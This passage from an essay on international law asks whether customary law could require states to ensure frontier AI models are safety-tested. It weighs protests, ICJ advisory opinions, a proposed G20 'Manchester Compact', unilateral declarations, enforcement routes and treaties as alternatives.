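The simplest step is to publish a national legal position, as many states have done for cyberspace. A useful position on AI would specify which models a state must ensure are tested, and for which risks. It would also identify whether this duty comes from the older duty of care or from a new custom, and separate legal claims from policy advice.

A protest is stronger evidence because it applies the rule to a particular state's conduct. To count for much, it should identify the conduct, name the rule and ask the other state to stop or make amends. Since 1979 the United States has systematically sent diplomatic protests against maritime claims it considers excessive, and its navy has sailed through many of the waters concerned. It never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but President Reagan announced in 1983 that it would follow the convention's rules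 on traditional uses of the oceans because they generally confirmed existing law. The United States therefore relies on custom for navigation rights that it could have obtained by joining the treaty.

Countries that wanted a testing rule could copy this method. They would require their own companies to test, and whenever a foreign company released an untested frontier model, they would send the company's government a note calling the release a breach. A dozen such notes would be much stronger evidence of a rule than one, especially if those governments answered that the tests had been adequate.

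Governments could also ask the International Law Commission to study AI. The Commission invites governments to submit their laws and legal views, and these replies can be evidence of custom. But its guide to custom took six years, and it might conclude that the rule those governments want does not exist.

The UN General Assembly can vote to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, so no single state can block the request. The Assembly requested an opinion on climate change in March 2023, after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu, and the Court delivered it in July 2025. More than 90 states took part in the hearings and explained what they thought the law was, which few would have done unprompted.

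If the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice today whether customary international law requires safety tests for frontier models, the Court would probably find no such specific rule, and opponents would cite that answer for years. Supporters would do better to ask what the existing duty of due diligence requires of a state that hosts a frontier developer.

### How the wording of the Manchester Compact would matter

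Britain may soon provide a test of declarations as evidence. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants agreement on four guardrails:

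- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

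The second and third guardrails resemble the candidate rules on disclosure and testing, but they describe what developers and experts would do and assign no duties to states. Burnham also said that humans "must always retain control over AI systems", but "must" in a political speech is not a claim about existing law.

Negotiators could word the testing commitment in several ways, with very different legal effects. These sentences are invented examples:

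| Possible wording | What it would show |
|---|---|
| "We encourage developers to test frontier models." | A shared policy, with no sign of a legal duty |
| "Each of us will require developers to test frontier models." | A promise of future practice, which would matter for custom once governments kept it |
| "International law requires states to take reasonable care over frontier AI, and this includes having models tested for severe risks." | Opinio juris, linked to an older duty |
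| "States have a customary duty to ensure that frontier models are tested before release." | Opinio juris for the candidate rule itself, though practice would still have to support it |

The compact will probably not be a treaty, but it could still include either of the last two sentences. The International Law Commission is studying non-binding agreements between states, and in 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on them. Under these conclusions, which Santalova gives in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, whether an agreement binds depends on what its participants intended, and an express statement that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. Santalova also reports a point made by the Commission's Vietnamese and Chinese members, that a non-binding agreement can refer to existing obligations. The G20 could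 therefore call the compact non-binding and still affirm in it that states owe each other a duty of care.

The United States would be hard to persuade. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that American officials would press the group not to create new bodies to govern AI. That objection concerns institutions, so it leaves some room for a sentence about law. But at talks in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). If the United States insisted on softer wording, the other governments could accept it and separately publish what they consider the law to be.

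Britain's own practice is a further weakness. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation. Legislating first would do more to build custom, because otherwise Britain would be urging a duty on others while its own AI Security Institute still relied on companies to volunteer their models. The government's order does make diplomatic sense, since it may not want to burden its companies alone. Still, a British statute requiring tests, introduced with a statement that international law demands them, would be better evidence of custom than a compact that only encouraged them.

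### A state can bind itself alone

A government that cannot persuade others can still make a promise that binds it in law. The leading authority is the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974. Australia and New Zealand had asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly several times that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last.

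The Court held that these statements had created a legal obligation. A public declaration binds the state that makes it if the state intends to be bound, and other states do not have to accept it or offer anything in return. France had never said that it considered itself legally bound, but the judges inferred its intention to be bound from the seniority of the speakers, their words and the circumstances. They ruled, by nine votes to six, that there was nothing left for the Court to decide. France moved its tests underground and did not test in the atmosphere again.

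The Court has since been careful about finding such promises. In 1986 it considered a remark by Mali's head of state, who had told a press agency that Mali would accept a mediation commission's findings on its border with Burkina Faso. The Court found no intention to be bound, noting that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one.

Such a declaration would suit nuclear launch decisions particularly well. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a "need" for human control. If China declared instead that it would never let software decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and that it considered this promise legally binding, it would have an obligation whatever the United States did. It could not revoke the promise arbitrarily, according to principles the International Law Commission adopted in 2006. The obligation would bind only China, but similar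 declarations by all nine nuclear-armed states would come close to the limited custom described earlier, provided that each government presented its promise as a duty the others also had.

### Who could enforce a customary rule?

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. Some states consent in advance by filing a declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with other states that have done the same. About 75 states have such declarations, many with large exceptions. Among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has one. France ended its acceptance in 1974, during the dispute over its nuclear tests, and the United States announced in 1985 that it was ending its own. Australia therefore could not have taken the United States to the Court over the Medicare breach without American consent, even if a customary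 duty to disclose had existed.

A treaty can include a clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, but a customary rule has no such clause. This is a serious gap for AI because the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, do not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

Even a judgment may change little. In June 1986 the Court ruled in *Nicaragua* that the United States had broken customary law by arming rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings. Later that year Congress approved another $100 million for the rebels. Nicaragua asked the Security Council, which can enforce the Court's judgments, to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then urged compliance by 94 votes to 3. A new Nicaraguan government dropped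 its claim in 1991 without receiving the compensation. Other states have obeyed judgments that required major concessions. Libya, for example, withdrew in 1994 from a strip of desert that the Court had awarded to Chad, but it had agreed to submit that dispute to the Court.

An injured state can also act without a court by taking countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes the offender. Normally it must first offer to negotiate and demand that the offender comply. The countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the breach ends. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from flying passengers on to Paris after they changed to a smaller plane in London. The United States prepared to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal held that this would have been a lawful response.

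A customary testing rule would allow something similar. If the United States let a company release an untested model that then caused serious damage in Japan, Japan could suspend an agreement to share technology. If the model had harmed nobody, it would be less clear which state was injured. In 2001 the International Law Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures on behalf of everyone. It may return to related questions in a study of obligations owed to the international community as a whole, a topic it added to its programme in July 2026. Countermeasures also favour powerful states, because a small country has few obligations it could suspend that would matter to the United States or China.

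Domestic courts are sometimes a better route. In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the US Supreme Court held that the navy had unlawfully seized two Cuban fishing boats during the war with Spain, because custom exempted such boats from capture. It ordered the government to pay over the money from their sale. But the Court said custom applied where there was no "controlling executive or legislative act", so an American statute permitting the release of untested AI models would prevail over a customary rule requiring tests. Germany's constitution, by contrast, places the general rules of international law above ordinary statutes.

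Canada's Supreme Court went further in 2020, when it allowed Eritrean workers to sue a Canadian mining company for alleged forced labour and other breaches of customary law. The company later settled. That case involved some of the most firmly established prohibitions in international law. A duty on states to regulate developers would be much harder to use in a claim against a company, though a citizen might be able to use that duty to challenge a regulator that had done nothing.

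### What a treaty could do better

Custom suits general duties. It could require a government to have dangerous models tested, but it could hardly specify how many hours experts must spend trying to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen, or which test score should delay a release. Treaty negotiators can write such details into an annex in one meeting if they agree.

A treaty can also create inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear sites because states have agreed to let it in, and no custom gives foreign officials a right to enter a data centre. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, wants a world AI organisation to learn from that system. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Huang proposes a treaty with general duties, followed by protocols that add stricter ones as governments become willing to accept them.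 Huang also admires a milder rule from civil aviation, which requires a country that departs from an international standard to notify the aviation agency. Such a rule would also help identify custom, because each notification would record the country's practice.

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish an organisation with a similar purpose, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that Russia and Brazil also signed. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with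 Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States was not among the founders.

The Chinese ministry says the organisation's aims include cooperation, global governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. Its account includes no testing standard or power to inspect, so the organisation falls well short of what Huang proposes. It could still contribute to custom if its members used it to adopt common testing requirements and then applied them at home as a matter of international law.

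Ease of amendment may be the strongest argument for a treaty, because definitions of "frontier model" go out of date quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, two-thirds of the parties can tighten limits on chemicals already covered if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds every party without a new round of ratification. AI negotiators could let parties adjust computing thresholds the same way. To change a customary rule, states have to build up a new practice and persuade others to accept it, and the first states to depart from the old rule may be breaking it.

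Custom is often assumed to be the faster route, but the record is mixed:

- Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl.
- The High Seas Treaty, on marine life beyond national waters, opened for signature in September 2023 and entered into force in January 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. Governments had spent many years negotiating it.
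- The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement took from 2021 to 2025 and thirteen formal rounds, while its tobacco convention took nearly a decade, according to ASIL's *Building the Ship while Sailing*.
- The coastal state's right to its continental shelf took about two decades to become custom.

A treaty is therefore usually quicker once the main powers want one. Custom has the advantage when those powers will not sign, or when a government accepts a rule but cannot get a treaty through its legislature. An American president ordinarily needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but can state that a rule is already custom without a vote.

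### Does custom change what states do?

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that customary law has little influence of its own. In "A Theory of Customary International Law" (1999) and a 2005 book, *The Limits of International Law*, they attribute the behaviour that lawyers call custom to states' interests. Sometimes states act alike because the same behaviour suits each of them. Sometimes a strong state forces weaker ones to comply. States may also benefit from following the same convention, whatever it is, or two states may show restraint because each can retaliate if the other doesn't.

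They reexamined the exemption from capture for fishing boats that the Supreme Court had enforced in *The Paquete Habana*. They argued that navies mostly left these boats alone when the boats were not worth capturing and seized them when there was a military reason to. If they were right, the judges had mistaken the navies' lack of interest in the boats for a legal duty to spare them.

Goldsmith and Posner's account fits much of the evidence on AI. A government that tests models for biological-weapons risks protects its own population, so it would run the tests even without an international rule. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If they use it, each will have a reason to keep sending warnings as long as the other does. Goldsmith and Posner doubt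 that such restraint can spread to many states, because cheating becomes harder to detect and every state would prefer to leave the punishment to others. If they are right, a worldwide testing duty would be weakest during a race between developers, when governments would most want others to obey it.

Andrew Guzman, another American law professor, gave the main reply in *How International Law Works* (2008). He argued that states care about their reputations, expect others to respond in kind and fear retaliation, and that a legal rule affects all three. A government that breaks a recognised obligation makes its next promise less believable, and the state it wronged may take countermeasures. A rule also changes what governments argue about. If there were a legal duty to test frontier models, the United States could no longer tell Japan that the release of an American model was an internal matter.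 It would have to defend the tests, claim an exception or admit that it was ignoring the law.

The aftermath of *Nicaragua* supports Goldsmith and Posner's view that a powerful state will give up little when it thinks its security is at stake. But most decisions about AI involve smaller stakes. A legal duty could help a regulator in Canada or South Korea resist pressure to waive a test, even if it did not restrain the United States or China in an AI race. Governments also act as if a rule's legal status matters. The nuclear powers denied that a treaty they never joined could contribute to custom, which they probably would not have bothered to do if they thought custom made no difference.

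### The fear that promises will harden into law

That caution could discourage useful promises. A government might be willing to promise to share test results with its allies, but decide not to if its lawyers warn that the promise could later count as evidence of a legal duty. States raised a related concern about the International Law Commission's work on non-binding agreements. According to Santalova, who assists the Commission's Russian member, they worried that legal rules would make such agreements less flexible.

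The fear has some basis. The Commission defines a non-binding agreement as one that creates no obligations "as such". Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, explained that these words leave room for other legal consequences, which some members of the Commission think include a role in forming custom. A disclaimer keeps the agreement from being a treaty, but what governments do and say afterwards can still be evidence of custom.

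A government can keep its conduct from suggesting a legal duty by repeating that the conduct is voluntary. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration despite the risk of suggesting such a duty.

Disclaimers weaken the case for a legal duty to test, as the cyber norms showed, but drafters could limit the damage by confining the disclaimer to new commitments. The Manchester Compact could state that its testing procedures are voluntary and that nothing in it reduces states' existing duties of care. A cautious government could then sign without accepting a specific testing rule, and a more ambitious one could still argue that the existing duties require tests.
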